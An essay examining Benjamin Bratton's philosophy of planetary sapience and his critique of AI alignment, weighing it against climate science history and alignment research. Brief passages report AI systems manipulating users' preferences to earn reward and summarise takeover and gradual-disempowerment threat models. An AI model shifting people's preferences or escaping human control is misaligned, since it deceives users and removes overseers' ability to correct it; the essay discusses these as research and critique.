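# Benjamin Bratton on planetary sapience and the purpose of AI

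## What does Benjamin Bratton mean by planetary sapience?

The philosopher Benjamin Bratton uses "planetary sapience" to mean Earth's capacity, through people and machines together, to model itself, judge its own condition and steer its future. He thinks Earth has begun to evolve this capacity. Since the middle of the twentieth century, people have covered the planet with satellites, sensors, cables and computers. Bratton holds that these have let people learn things about Earth that they couldn't learn before, above all that its climate is changing. He sees AI as a recent part of the same history. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, or in keeping with human values. Bratton proposes to start from the planet that gave rise to both human and machine intelligence, and to ask what machine intelligence is for.

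Bratton is a professor of speculative design and the philosophy of technology at the University of California, San Diego. His best-known book, *The Stack: On Software and Sovereignty*, is about computing as a worldwide infrastructure. He directs Antikythera, a think tank that the Berggruen Institute launched in 2022 in partnership with the One Project foundation. It is named after a Greek astronomical calculator from about 200 BCE that was found in a shipwreck in 1901. Since 2024 Bratton has also been a visiting researcher with a Google team called Paradigms of Intelligence. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) all list the team as an affiliation in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*.

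### Planetary-scale computation

Bratton calls the hardware and software behind all this "planetary-scale computation", meaning the world's sensors, satellites, cables, data centres, software and devices taken as one structure. Nobody designed it as a whole. Armies, telephone companies, universities and advertisers built pieces for their own purposes, usually on top of what others had already built, which is why Bratton calls it an "accidental megastructure" in *A New Philosophy Of Planetary Computation*.

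*The Stack* divides the structure into six layers, and a person who checks tomorrow's weather on a phone uses all of them. The person is the User, though a program that requested the same forecast would be one too. The screen is the Interface. The Address layer holds the numbers that let the phone and the distant server locate each other. Signals cross the City layer of streets, buildings and urban networks to reach the Cloud layer, which consists of data centres and the companies that run them. The Earth layer, beneath all the others, supplies the electricity and the minerals.

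The Long Now Foundation published an essay on Antikythera's programme before the think tank launched its journal in 2025. The essay uses "planetary computation" to mean both the apparatus itself and everything the apparatus lets people find out about the planet that they could not otherwise have thought of. Most of Bratton's philosophy depends on the second meaning, which he usually introduces with a thought experiment.

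In *Planetary Sapience*, a 2021 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Bratton asks the reader to imagine the Blue Marble, the photograph of the whole Earth taken by the Apollo 17 astronauts in 1972, as a very fast film of the planet's entire 4.5 billion years. Continents break apart and rejoin, life appears, and the atmosphere changes. In the last moments, clouds of satellites and a layer of metal and glass form around the planet. If the film were two hours long, the age of computers would take up about a ten-thousandth of a second, far less than one frame. The film presents data centres as part of the planet's history, in the same sequence as oceans and forests. It proves nothing by itself, and Bratton grants that it cannot answer the question it raises, which is what all this computation is for.

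His preliminary answer is that it shows intelligent beings where they came from. He distinguishes instrumental technologies, which matter mainly for what they do, from epistemological technologies, which matter mainly for what they reveal. Microscopes, for example, revealed microbes that already existed and permanently changed how people saw a kitchen table. A machine can belong to both kinds. The cables and data centres that carry climate data also move money and reshape landscapes, so the distinction probably works better for sorting effects than for sorting machines.

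Bratton credits the idea to Stanisław Lem, the Polish science-fiction writer. How much of it comes from Lem is unclear, but the definition is Bratton's own. In the 2021 essay, Bratton presents "epistemological technology" as a phrase "after" Lem. In the later interview, he gives Lem's phrase as "existential technologies" and draws a related contrast himself, between instrumental and epistemological. Konior's *Existential Technologies* discusses Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, a work of futurology from the 1960s, but presents existential technologies as a concept that her own essay proposes. She builds it from Lem's passing remark, which he never returns to, that humans have so far not grown in stature and only their capacity for good and evil has expanded. The closest thing to Bratton's meaning in her account is Lem's "gnostic machine", which would produce theories with more variables than human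 science can handle.

### How climate change became known

Bratton's most frequent example is climate change. *Planetary Sapience* calls the knowledge of it an accomplishment of planetary-scale computation, a phrase that covers several different activities.

People begin by measuring. Weather stations record air temperature, and ships and buoys record sea temperature. Satellites detect the radiation Earth gives off, and ice cores preserve air bubbles from long before thermometers existed. Hardly any of this data is usable as collected. Storey (2025), in *Encountering the Biomachinic Planet*, takes from the historian Paul Edwards the term "data friction" for the time and effort needed to bring masses of records together in a form fit for calculation. Stations move, for example, and sailors who used to measure seawater in buckets start reading a thermometer in the engine's water intake. Satellite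 data also needs a program to infer temperature from radiation. Researchers are already modelling when they correct for such things, fill the gaps between stations and calculate a global figure, so even what looks like plain sensing involves modelling.

The climate model itself then divides the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid and calculates, in short time steps, how heat, water and momentum pass between neighbouring cells. Researchers run it once with the main influences on the climate since the nineteenth century (greenhouse gases, industrial haze, changes in the sun and volcanic eruptions) and again with only the sun and volcanoes, then compare both results with the observed record. The run without human influence serves as a control, since there is no second Earth to experiment on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment estimated that humans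 caused about 1.07 °C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, and that the effect of natural influences was between 0.1 °C of cooling and 0.1 °C of warming.

Climate models cannot settle how much warming is too much or who should pay to prevent it. Bratton agrees, and told *Noema* that nobody computes the political and social implications directly. In the essay that the Long Now Foundation carried, he writes that sentience becomes sapience when "sensory awareness becomes judgment and governance". By that definition, a planet with superb climate models and no ability to act on them would be sentient at most. Bratton is also cautious about how far this process has gone, writing that planetary systems have evolved the capacity to monitor and model themselves and, "hopefully", to correct themselves on purpose.

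By "judgment," Bratton seems to mean judgment about what should happen to the planet. His distinction depends on this narrower meaning, because researchers use judgment at every stage, for instance when they decide which ship readings to trust.

### What people knew without the computers

*Planetary Sapience* states the historical claim too strongly. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by roughly 5 to 6 °C. The IPCC's likely range today is 2.5 to 4 °C, so his estimate was high, but not absurdly high. In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar gathered records from about 200 weather stations and found that the world had warmed by around 0.005 °C a year for half a century. He attributed about 0.003 °C of that yearly warming to carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Bratton dates planetary-scale computation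 to the mid-twentieth century, after both men had published these results.

The age of the Earth is an even worse example. Bratton lists it among the things that the planet's new "smart exoskeleton" can calculate, but the American geochemist Clair Patterson settled it in 1956, at 4.55 billion years, by measuring lead in meteorites. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the proportions of different forms of lead indicate a meteorite's age. Patterson needed an extremely clean laboratory and a mass spectrometer, which is surely an epistemological technology but fits in a room. He did not need a satellite or a network.

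A defender could say, reasonably as history, that Callendar's weather stations were already a planetary sensing system, with Callendar as the computer. But planetary-scale computation would then date back to the age of the telegraph, and Bratton would be saying little more than that people learned about the planet by collecting observations and doing sums.

The Long Now essay says more carefully that the scientific image of climate change "as we know it" would not exist without satellites, sensors and, above all, supercomputer simulations. That claim is sound. Callendar could show that temperatures at the stations had risen and could offer a plausible cause, but he could not simulate the same half-century without the coal. Hand calculation cannot follow the circulation of the atmosphere or separate the effect of a volcano from that of a power station. Computers turned a reasonable suspicion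 into a measured change with an established cause. Although Callendar had the measurement and much of the explanation, he expected the warming to do good by holding off the glaciers, which is nearly the opposite of the practical conclusion most governments profess now.

Bratton has a better example for the strong claim, the Event Horizon Telescope. Radio telescopes across the globe observed the galaxy M87 at the same time, and computers combined their recordings into the image of a black hole published in 2019. No single dish could be large enough to produce this image, and no one could combine the recordings by hand. But the discovery is about a distant galaxy, and people learn rather little from it about the condition of the Earth.

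### Does the planet know anything?

Bratton often writes as if Earth itself were making discoveries, and he has predecessors in this. James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis's Gaia hypothesis holds that living things keep the planet habitable through feedbacks that dampen changes in conditions such as temperature. The priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described the noosphere, from the Greek for mind, as a collective realm of reason spread around the globe.

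In *What Can a Planet Do?*, Bratton says he won't disagree if a "Gaia person" replies that the planet has always sensed and modelled itself. The difference seems to be that Gaian feedback can work without anyone representing it, whereas a climate model is a representation that people can inspect, argue over and correct. He is firmer about the noosphere, and in the Long Now essay he rejects the picture of a single planetary mind in favour of many kinds of intelligence at many scales. His allies do not always follow him. In *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness*, Gardels introduced Bratton's essay to *Noema*'s readers through Teilhard's "global mind" and described the planet as a single self-regulating organism. Bratton's own imagery is not always consistent with his view either, since he pictures Earth, through the Event Horizon Telescope, as a singular form opening its eye.

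The idea that the planet knows its climate is changing is hard to defend if taken literally. Some of its inhabitants know, and their knowledge is collective, since nobody could hold all of it and a specialist in ice cores takes the sea-temperature record on trust. But a group of people on a planet is not the planet. Bratton might answer that a person knows things even though the liver takes no part in it. Still, what a person knows guides the whole body, as when someone sees a car coming and their legs move. On that comparison, Earth would know about its climate only if the knowledge guided what happens on Earth.

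Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, propose a similar standard based on astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. They define planetary intelligence as the acquisition and application of collective knowledge at a planetary scale, integrated into the planet's coupled systems, such as air, oceans and life. Their closest example is the international response to ozone-destroying chemicals. They call even this response "nascent", because individuals and governments still made the decisions locally.

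Frank and colleagues sort planets into four stages. In an immature biosphere, life has little effect on the planet, and in a mature one it has a great deal. In an immature technosphere, technology alters the planet unintentionally. In a mature technosphere, a civilisation deliberately keeps its activity within the planet's limits. Today's Earth is an immature technosphere. It has the networks and the flows of meaningful information, but lacks what biologists call autopoiesis, a system's ability to keep producing the conditions it needs to continue. Frank and colleagues therefore rank it below the Earth of the mature biosphere, before technology existed.

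To describe the instability they use a ratio from earlier modelling:

$$\gamma = \frac{S \, P \, N}{B \, \Delta T}$$

Here $S$ is how strongly the climate responds to a doubling of carbon dioxide, $P$ the carbon dioxide each person produces, $N$ the largest population the planet can carry, $B$ the birth rate without technology, and $\Delta T$ the temperature change the civilisation can tolerate. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the civilisation pushes the climate faster than the planet's own processes, and temperatures leave the tolerable range within a few generations. In one run starting from 1850 conditions, trouble begins around the year 2800 and the population halves within three centuries. That date alone shows that the run is an illustration, not a forecast. According to the University of Rochester, the researchers call the whole proposal a "thought experiment", and nobody has a way to measure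 planetary intelligence.

By this standard, and by Bratton's own requirement that it include judgment and governance, planetary sapience has mostly not been achieved yet. But *Planetary Sapience* sometimes reads as though the satellites and cables had already brought it about.

### Revealed or constructed?

Tobias Rees, a philosopher who directed another Berggruen programme, objects instead to the idea that technology reveals "the planetary", the Earth understood as one connected system. In an interview with Gilman, *Planetary Politics From Inside The Prison-House Of Language*, Rees agrees with Bratton that nobody would know of the planetary without technology. But he thinks sensors, satellites and computers produce a new object of knowledge, the whole-Earth system, which "did not and could not exist before". Rees thinks that talk of revealing brings back the idea of a timeless truth waiting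 to be found. Gilman suggested a compromise, in which technology both uncovers and intensifies the planetary, but Rees rejected it because "uncovered" still implies that the planetary was always there.

Part of this disagreement comes from discussing two different things, a constructed measurement and a physical process. The global mean temperature is an average that nobody has ever felt, and researchers construct it from corrected records, with a baseline they chose. But carbon dioxide absorbed infrared radiation before anyone existed to notice. Bratton's account allows for both points. He writes that computation does not bring the planetary condition into being, and he also calls the Anthropocene, the proposed age of human domination of the Earth, a second-order concept derived from computation.

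Bratton and Rees mainly disagree about whether the object could have existed without the technology. Arrhenius and Callendar estimated the effect of carbon dioxide on the temperature of the whole Earth without any of the machines that, on Rees's account, produce the thing they were estimating, which is a difficulty for Rees. Rees could reply that they studied a simpler object, a balance of heat, and that the Earth system of microbes, oceans and air came later. Still, later researchers could discover that Arrhenius's figure was too high because they were trying to estimate the same quantity he was. This history supports Bratton here, although it counts against his strong claim for computers.

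Rees's view still applies to the choices that go into the picture. A global average can hide a drought in one region behind a mild year in another, and Storey similarly complains that data sets built to work at planetary scale smooth away local differences. People who rely on such a picture need to know who chose its measures and what those measures leave out.

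## Why does he think AI should not simply follow human values?

Bratton's case against taking human values as the final guide for AI starts with chemistry, billions of years before humans existed. In the essay that the Long Now Foundation carried, he argues that selection was already at work then. Stable molecules lasted, and some became parts of larger ones. Eventually some of these structures took in enough energy and material to copy themselves. Evolution then favoured organisms that made their surroundings easier to live in, as beavers do by damming a stream. Bratton calls this making of things outside oneself "allopoiesis", in contrast to autopoiesis, or self-production.

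Building on a larger scale takes cooperation, which rewards intelligence. Creatures that could imagine a different world and describe it to each other could plan what to make, and this required language. Writing, engines and computers followed, each built on what came before, and Bratton calls every such support a "scaffold". Intelligence had always made things, and with AI it began to make intelligence too. He expects AI to be a scaffold as well, for something nobody can foresee, so he considers it a serious mistake to call AI merely a tool.

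### Assembly theory

Bratton acknowledges that he draws here on assembly theory, the work of the astrobiologist Sara Walker and the chemist Lee Cronin. The theory measures how much history it takes to produce an object. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. If letters stand in for atoms, building "banana" one letter at a time takes five joins. Making "ba" and "na", joining them, and then adding "na" again takes only four.

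Sharma, Czégel, Lachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, combine this index with a count of copies:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{a_i}\,\frac{n_i - 1}{N_T}$$

Here $N$ is the number of different kinds of object in a sample, $a_i$ is the assembly index of kind $i$, $n_i$ is its number of copies, and $N_T$ is the total number of objects. A kind with only one copy adds nothing to the sum, because chance might produce a complex molecule once. Thousands of copies suggest that some process selected the molecule and kept making it.

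In *AI Is Life*, Walker extends this outlook to technology. She uses "life" to mean anything that only evolution and selection can produce, and "alive" to mean actively taking part in that process. A dead cat is life but isn't alive. A satellite is also life, because nobody could launch one until evolution had produced creatures able to work out the laws of gravity. Walker thinks AI may be the next major transition in the planet's evolution, like the earlier move from single cells to bodies.

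Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and colleagues (2024) argue in *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity* that the theory's index amounts to a familiar kind of data compression and explains nothing about selection. Bratton could probably give up the formula and keep most of his account, because ordinary history already shows that chatbots could not exist before language. His bigger difficulty is that AI's place in a 3.8-billion-year lineage does little to show that human values should adapt to it. Landmines and leaded petrol belong to the same lineage, and nobody thinks human values should adapt to them.

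Bratton thinks AI differs from other tools because it can know things. He makes this point in "After Alignment", a June 2023 lecture in London that Antikythera has published in full. A climate scientist can use a neural network to fill gaps in ocean records, much as an earlier scientist used a slide rule. But an AI system might also choose the records, propose a hypothesis and notice that the result is odd. AI would then be part of what understands the planet, as well as a tool for understanding it, and it might discover things that people never asked about and don't want to hear.

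### Synthetic intelligence and the wrong move

Bratton prefers the term "synthetic intelligence" for this. In *Planetary Sapience* he takes the distinction from the economist Herbert Simon. An artificial diamond, on this usage, is a piece of plastic that looks like one, while a synthetic diamond comes from a laboratory and has the same molecular structure as a stone from a mine. Synthetic intelligence is likewise the real thing. (Bratton doesn't keep to this usage. Elsewhere in the same essay he wants to "reclaim the artificial" as a word for what people design.)

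The comparison with laboratory diamonds is limited because nobody can test for intelligence the way a jeweller tests a diamond. Bratton also says that most of what machine intelligence does looks nothing like human thought, so it can't match human intelligence as a laboratory diamond matches a natural one. His claim has to rest on what systems can do. If intelligence is largely the ability to solve problems by whatever means, as he suggests in the lecture, plenty of current AI is intelligent.

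Bratton also uses "synthetic" to mean the combination of human and machine thinking into something neither could manage alone. His example is the 2016 match in Seoul between Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished experts. Bratton writes that Lee's move 35 in the next game was just as creative, and that Lee would never have found it without seeing what AlphaGo had done.

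The game record gives this little support. Lee did play move 35 of game three, since he had Black and Black plays the odd-numbered moves, but he lost that game. The reply that admirers called a "divine move" was move 78 of game four. AlphaGo answered it badly and lost its only game of the five. Bratton has probably confused the two moves. Even move 78 wouldn't prove much, since Lee was famous for brilliant moves long before AlphaGo existed, and he said afterwards that it was the only move he could see.

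Better evidence came later from Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), they used a strong Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play hardly changed for decades, then rose after AI beat the best humans. Players also departed from familiar sequences more often, and their new moves were better. Some of this may be memorisation of moves that programs recommend, but on the whole it supports Bratton's view that people can learn from a machine to see a game differently. Lee himself retired in 2019, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated", which fits poorly with the idea of AI as a collaborator.

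### "AI is us" and "AI is not us"

"After Alignment" compares two popular complaints about AI. The first, which Bratton associates with AI ethics, is that AI merely reflects the societies that build it, including their prejudices and unequal economies. The second, from discussions of alignment, is that AI differs dangerously from humans and needs to follow human values. Bratton asks how AI can be bad both because it is like us and because it is unlike us. He answers that both can be true, but only if society also changes in response to AI.

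Bratton uses "reflectionism" for the belief that AI does or should mirror humans. He traces part of it to a misuse of the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed that passing for a person in conversation was enough for a machine to count as intelligent. Later critics treated passing as a requirement, which would rule out a machine that reasoned well in an unfamiliar way. Bratton accepts that AI reflects the culture around it but rejects the idea that it is only a reflection, partly because a fixation on humanlike behavior hides deeper similarities. For instance, he thinks brains and language models both work by repeated prediction, although nobody set out to copy that from the brain.

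The contradiction is weaker than he makes it sound. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2018 that Amazon had built a program to rate job applicants and trained it on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. It learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon wanted good engineers, but the program looked for people like its past applicants. It pursued a goal its makers hadn't intended because it accurately reproduced the pattern in those CVs.

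Bratton could accept all of this, since he calls the opposition he draws a "cartoon binary". But then the Amazon example gives no reason for society to adapt to AI. Amazon needed a program that did what it was supposed to do, which is alignment in the ordinary sense, and the company abandoned the project.

### What serious alignment research assumes

In the lecture, Bratton concedes that he is describing the popular form of alignment, not the deeper research. He is less careful a year later in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, where he writes that the whole alignment project rests on a leap of faith that human values are self-evident, discoverable and universal.

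Much alignment research assumes nearly the opposite of Bratton's view. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that doesn't know what its human partner wants and has to infer it from the person's behavior. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite disagreeing about morality. Sorensen, Moore, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, set out several ways for a model to handle disagreement, including presenting the range of reasonable answers instead of choosing one. Other research addresses how values change over time. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on texts from nine centuries to test whether an AI could follow moral change and avoid locking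 in the views of its own day.

Part of Bratton's complaint still applies. The robot in the 2016 paper is uncertain about the person's goals, but those goals stay fixed, and nothing the robot discovers can count against them. Bratton wants to leave room for discoveries that count against people's goals.

### Two-way alignment and the telescope

Bratton supports "alignment" with a small "a", the practical work of making AI do what someone intends. He uses "Alignment" with a capital "A" for the belief that matching human values is enough to guide AI in the long run, which he calls insufficient and even dangerous in the Long Now essay. He fears "overfitting", a term from statistics for a model that fits its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. An AI fitted too closely to people's current preferences would preserve their mistakes. His example in the lecture is prudish chatbots,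 which developers had made avoid talking about sex and violence, though both shaped the evolution of animal intelligence, including our own.

He instead proposes two-way alignment, in which AI adapts to the wisdom of human culture and culture adapts to what AI reveals. His model for this is the telescope. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. This contradicted the old Earth-centred system, in which Venus always stayed between the Earth and the Sun and so could never look nearly full. Astronomers had to give up that system, and churchmen had to reinterpret the biblical passages in which the Sun moves. The Catholic Church kept Copernicus on its list of forbidden books until 1835. A telescope that showed people only the sky they expected would not have forced these changes, but it would have been useless.

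Unlike telescopes, however, AI systems can have goals and be trained on people's approval. Carroll, Foote, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, showed that when people's preferences can shift, common training methods may reward an AI system for shifting them. For example, a video service can please its viewers by finding what they like or by changing their tastes to favor what is easy to supply. Under two-way alignment, these outcomes would be hard to tell apart, because in both cases the culture has adapted to the machine.

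Galileo's rivals could look at Venus for themselves. When people can't similarly check an AI's finding, they have to know the system is honest before they let the finding change their minds. Making the system honest is alignment with a small "a", which Bratton calls a short-term tactic, but his long-term proposal would depend on it for as long as anyone followed the proposal.

### Can a discovery show which values should change?

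Suppose the AI is honest and the finding is true. *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls* (Pardo, Fristrup, Lolchuragi et al., 2024) describes a machine-learning analysis of 469 elephant calls. The model identified which elephant a call was meant for 27.5 per cent of the time, against about 8 per cent for control data. Elephants also responded more strongly to recordings of calls originally addressed to them.

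This is a disclosure in Bratton's sense, and it might reasonably change how someone thinks elephants should be treated, but only if they already cared about animals with complex social lives. Someone who valued elephants purely for ivory could accept every figure without changing their view. Similarly, AlphaGo's move 37 changed what players thought about how to win, but had no bearing on whether winning was worth wanting.

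Facts can still undermine a value that rests on a false belief. If people think human beings deserve respect because they alone are intelligent, then AI removes that reason. They could conclude that humans deserve less respect, that some machines deserve more, or that respect should depend on the capacity to suffer rather than on intelligence. The existence of intelligent machines doesn't settle which conclusion is right, so people have to choose using some other value.

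A defender of Bratton could say that values change whether or not such arguments are settled, as they did after Copernicus and Darwin. But they didn't always change for the better. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton concluded from evolution that societies should breed better people, and American states later sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. The eugenicists also believed they were bringing culture into line with what science had revealed. Bratton therefore needs a standard for telling good adaptations from bad ones. He proposes the long-term viability of the planet, which is itself a value.

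### Fear of extinction

*The Five Stages Of AI Grief* (2024) borrows its structure from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, who described denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance in people facing death. Bratton applies these stages to Western reactions to AI. He classes alignment and most AI policy as bargaining, and the expectation of catastrophe as depression. He thinks people are grieving for the belief that intelligence belongs to humans alone.

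Bratton does not rate acceptance above the other stages. People at this stage see AI as the outcome of evolutionary forces beyond anyone's control. That is close to his own view, so he has reason to be wary of it, and he asks whether it is really acquiescence. People who believe that things could not have gone otherwise need not feel guilty, since they think they had no choice. He prefers what he calls "non-grief", the view that today's AI is certainly not AI's final form and that nobody should treat it as fixed.

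He is harsher about "doomers", the people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He suggests that the idea flatters people in the industry, because being able to end the world would make them very important. He also says that research at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom was explicitly about low-probability catastrophes, and that later enthusiasts dropped the "low probability" part. That is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which said it would be misguided to put the combined risk from all sources below 25 per cent.

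In *Agentworld*, a 2026 research brief, Bratton devotes a whole page to two lines, "P(weird) = high" and "P(doom) = low". He gives no numbers or reasons for either. Later he explains hostility to AI as psychological projection and compares it to hostility towards immigrants. He calls the five stages a typology and denies that they are a psychological diagnosis, but most of what he says about fear of extinction diagnoses the people who feel it. The diagnosis may be accurate for some of them, but something can be dangerous even if people fear it for silly reasons.

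One of Bratton's arguments is against the idea of a single runaway superintelligence, and it matters mainly for how he would govern AI. In the Long Now essay, he also argues that scaffolds survive what people build on them. Language, for example, did not put an end to living cells. He states this as a general rule, but it has exceptions. Horses carried the American economy into the age of engines, yet the number of horses and mules in the country fell from about 26 million around 1915 to roughly 3 million by 1960.

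Some of the people Bratton is diagnosing see weirdness as the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't precisely choose the goals those systems end up with. They think a very capable system with strange goals could destroy humanity without malice, as a side effect of using the world's resources for something else. Their near-certainty of doom depends on how powerful such a system becomes and whether anyone could stop it, and both are open to dispute. But if they are right about training, a high probability of weirdness makes doom more likely, so Bratton can't simply contrast the two.

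Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) make an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that is harder for Bratton to answer, because it doesn't depend on superintelligence or a sudden takeover. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because these institutions couldn't run without human participation. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people, and people lose the means to make them do so. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, but the loss of control could still become permanent and end in catastrophe.

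In *Agentworld*, Bratton recommends "deep and rapid diffusion" of AI as the best route to two-way alignment. He expects machines to do most of the thinking while humans remain "normatively central but computationally secondary". Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that people could stay central for long once nobody needed their work, and Bratton doesn't address it in his brief.

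## What does he think AI should be for?

Bratton wants AI to spread quickly, but he thinks the companies with the most computers use them badly. In *Planetary Sapience*, he complains that commercial planetary-scale computation exists mainly to model individual people and "predict their next impulse". In a podcast remark that appears in HOLO's *Benjamin Bratton on the Misuse of Planetary-Scale Computation*, he calls the modelling of consumer behaviour "one of the world-historical misuses of a technology", when the same machines could serve astronomy and climate research.

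The companies' accounts support him, at least on revenue. Advertising brought in about three-quarters of the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and nearly all of Meta's. Revenue is a poor guide to what the computers do, though, and many of those built since Bratton's 2021 essay run chatbots and coding assistants. He would probably worry about these too, since they give each user what they ask for. In his talk *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation*, Bratton (2025) says the slot machine is arguably the pinnacle of human-centred design.

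Bratton wants computing to focus on ecological processes instead of individual users. In the "After Alignment" lecture, he proposes treating data about people as one part of ecological data. Data about a shopping trip, for example, might then be used to track the movement of food, fuel and packaging, rather than to predict what the shopper will buy next.

In practice the two kinds of data are hard to separate. Will Marshall, who runs the satellite company Planet, argues in *Planetary Intelligence* that satellite images could do for models of the physical world what internet text did for chatbots. The uses he has in mind include spotting "dark" ships, which have switched off their tracking signals, and buildings that lack permits. Once a planning officer looks up who owns a house, a picture of its roof becomes information about a person.

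### Terraforming the Earth

In science fiction, terraforming means making another planet habitable. Bratton applies the word to Earth. He thinks people have been terraforming it by accident for centuries and now need to reshape it on purpose, so that complex life can last. In *Cómo evitar el colapso*, a chapter from the Spanish edition of his book on the subject, Bratton (2021) argues that people caused climate change and that the response must be just as artificial. He imagines a ten-year or hundred-year plan, and notes that Amazon and Walmart already plan on an enormous scale, but for other purposes.

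*Planetary Sapience* lists nine kinds of measure. Some would act on the environment, such as geoengineering, denser cities and automation designed as part of an ecology. Others would change living things through biotechnology, gene therapy and reproductive technologies. Bratton also wants to provide universal medical care, cultivate machine intelligence, move some human activity into space and assemble "governing intelligences" to organise the whole effort.

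The list is odd. Bratton doesn't rank the measures, estimate their cost or say how anyone would know whether they had worked. The list also omits burning less coal and oil, although the Spanish chapter discusses decarbonisation.

The list rests on what Bratton calls a paradox. Intelligence capable of understanding a planet is extremely rare and fragile, and its rise has caused much of the damage that now threatens it. In the 2025 talk, he argues in evolutionary terms that complex intelligence clearly helps a species in the short run but may eventually destroy the conditions it needs. He concludes that people will have to create most of the conditions for intelligence to survive artificially, without being able to control everything that follows.

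The paradox is persuasive partly because it treats intelligence as a single actor. Chancel (2022), in *Global carbon inequality over 1990–2019*, estimated that the top tenth of emitters produced 48 per cent of the world's emissions in 2019, and the bottom half about 12 per cent. The people most exposed to the damage are largely not the ones who did most of it.

Storey objects that treating the planet as a machine makes it seem programmable and plays down its unpredictability. Bratton denies seeking mastery or total control. This fairly answers the charge of arrogance, but it makes the programme look riskier. Engineers who can't control the results of their work have good reason to start with small, reversible interventions, and nothing in Bratton's list favours those.

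### Whole Earth Codec

Whole Earth Codec, a design scenario that nobody has built, gives a fuller picture of what he wants AI to do. A codec is a program that encodes and decodes data. Christina Lu, Dalena Tran and Connor Cook devised the scenario at an Antikythera studio in 2023. The project list in Antikythera's *2024 Research Studio, CSM, London* describes it as a "massive, multi-modal foundation model trained on ecological data", meaning a large AI model that handles several kinds of data and that people can adapt to many tasks.

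The system would begin with sensors worldwide. In the Antikythera lecture, Bratton asks for "impersonal, ecological and systemic data" but doesn't specify the instruments. In a forest, they might include satellites measuring reflected light, microphones recording birds and probes in the soil. A timber company's felling records would also help, but the company might refuse to share them.

For private data like this, Bratton suggests federated learning, which *Beyond Data Silos* illustrates with hospitals in different countries that train one model without any patient record leaving its hospital. A coordinator sends every participant a copy of the model. Each participant trains the copy on its own data and returns only the adjusted parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. The coordinator averages them, sends out the improved model and repeats the process. McMahan,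 Moore, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the standard formula:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the new shared set of parameters, $K$ is the number of participants, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set that participant $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is its number of training examples and $n$ is the total number of examples. A participant with a thousand times as many examples gets a thousand times as much weight. In a planetary system, that would favour places that could already afford the most sensors, unless the designers corrected for it.

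Bratton says only that federated learning could protect privacy "in principle", and he is right to be cautious. Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed private training images from the kind of updates that participants send, as they report in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). Adding statistical noise to the updates makes this harder but usually makes the model less accurate.

The next step is to combine data as different as birdsong and soil moisture, which Bratton describes as converting them into a "generic syntax". Existing multimodal models do this by turning each kind of data into lists of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most chatbots, then uses self-attention to weigh each item against the others. It could learn that birds tend to go quiet when the soil dries out or a road appears in the satellite image.

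In the lecture, Bratton uses self-attention as an image of a planet observing itself. He contrasts this with the panopticon, a prison in which a hidden guard can watch every inmate, because the planet would be both observer and observed. The comparison doesn't work as engineering, because the "self" in self-attention means only that the model compares parts of its input with one another, which surveillance camera software can also do.

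The outputs are the vaguest part of the scenario. Users could mix and match inputs and outputs, so someone might supply sound recordings and receive a map of where a forest is declining. People or machines would act on the map, and the sensors would record the resulting changes in the forest. Bratton calls a model that affects what it models a "recursive simulation". The scenario leaves out how anyone would get from the map to a decision about the forest.

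### The models that already exist

Parts of the scenario already exist. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025) introduced a model that combines optical satellite images, radar, laser measurements of height and climate simulations. It summarises a year of observations for each ten-metre square of the world's land and coastal waters in an "embedding", a list of 64 numbers. Researchers can compare these embeddings to see where land has changed, or use them to make maps.

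AlphaEarth's error rate was on average 24 per cent lower than those of the other methods in its tests, which used 15 datasets, according to The Decoder. A reduction of that size would cut 20 wrong squares in every hundred to about 15. Its summaries need a sixteenth of the storage of those from the other AI systems Google DeepMind tested. *TESSERA* (2025) describes an open model that produces similar yearly summaries from optical and radar images and matched or beat specialised models in most comparisons across five tasks.

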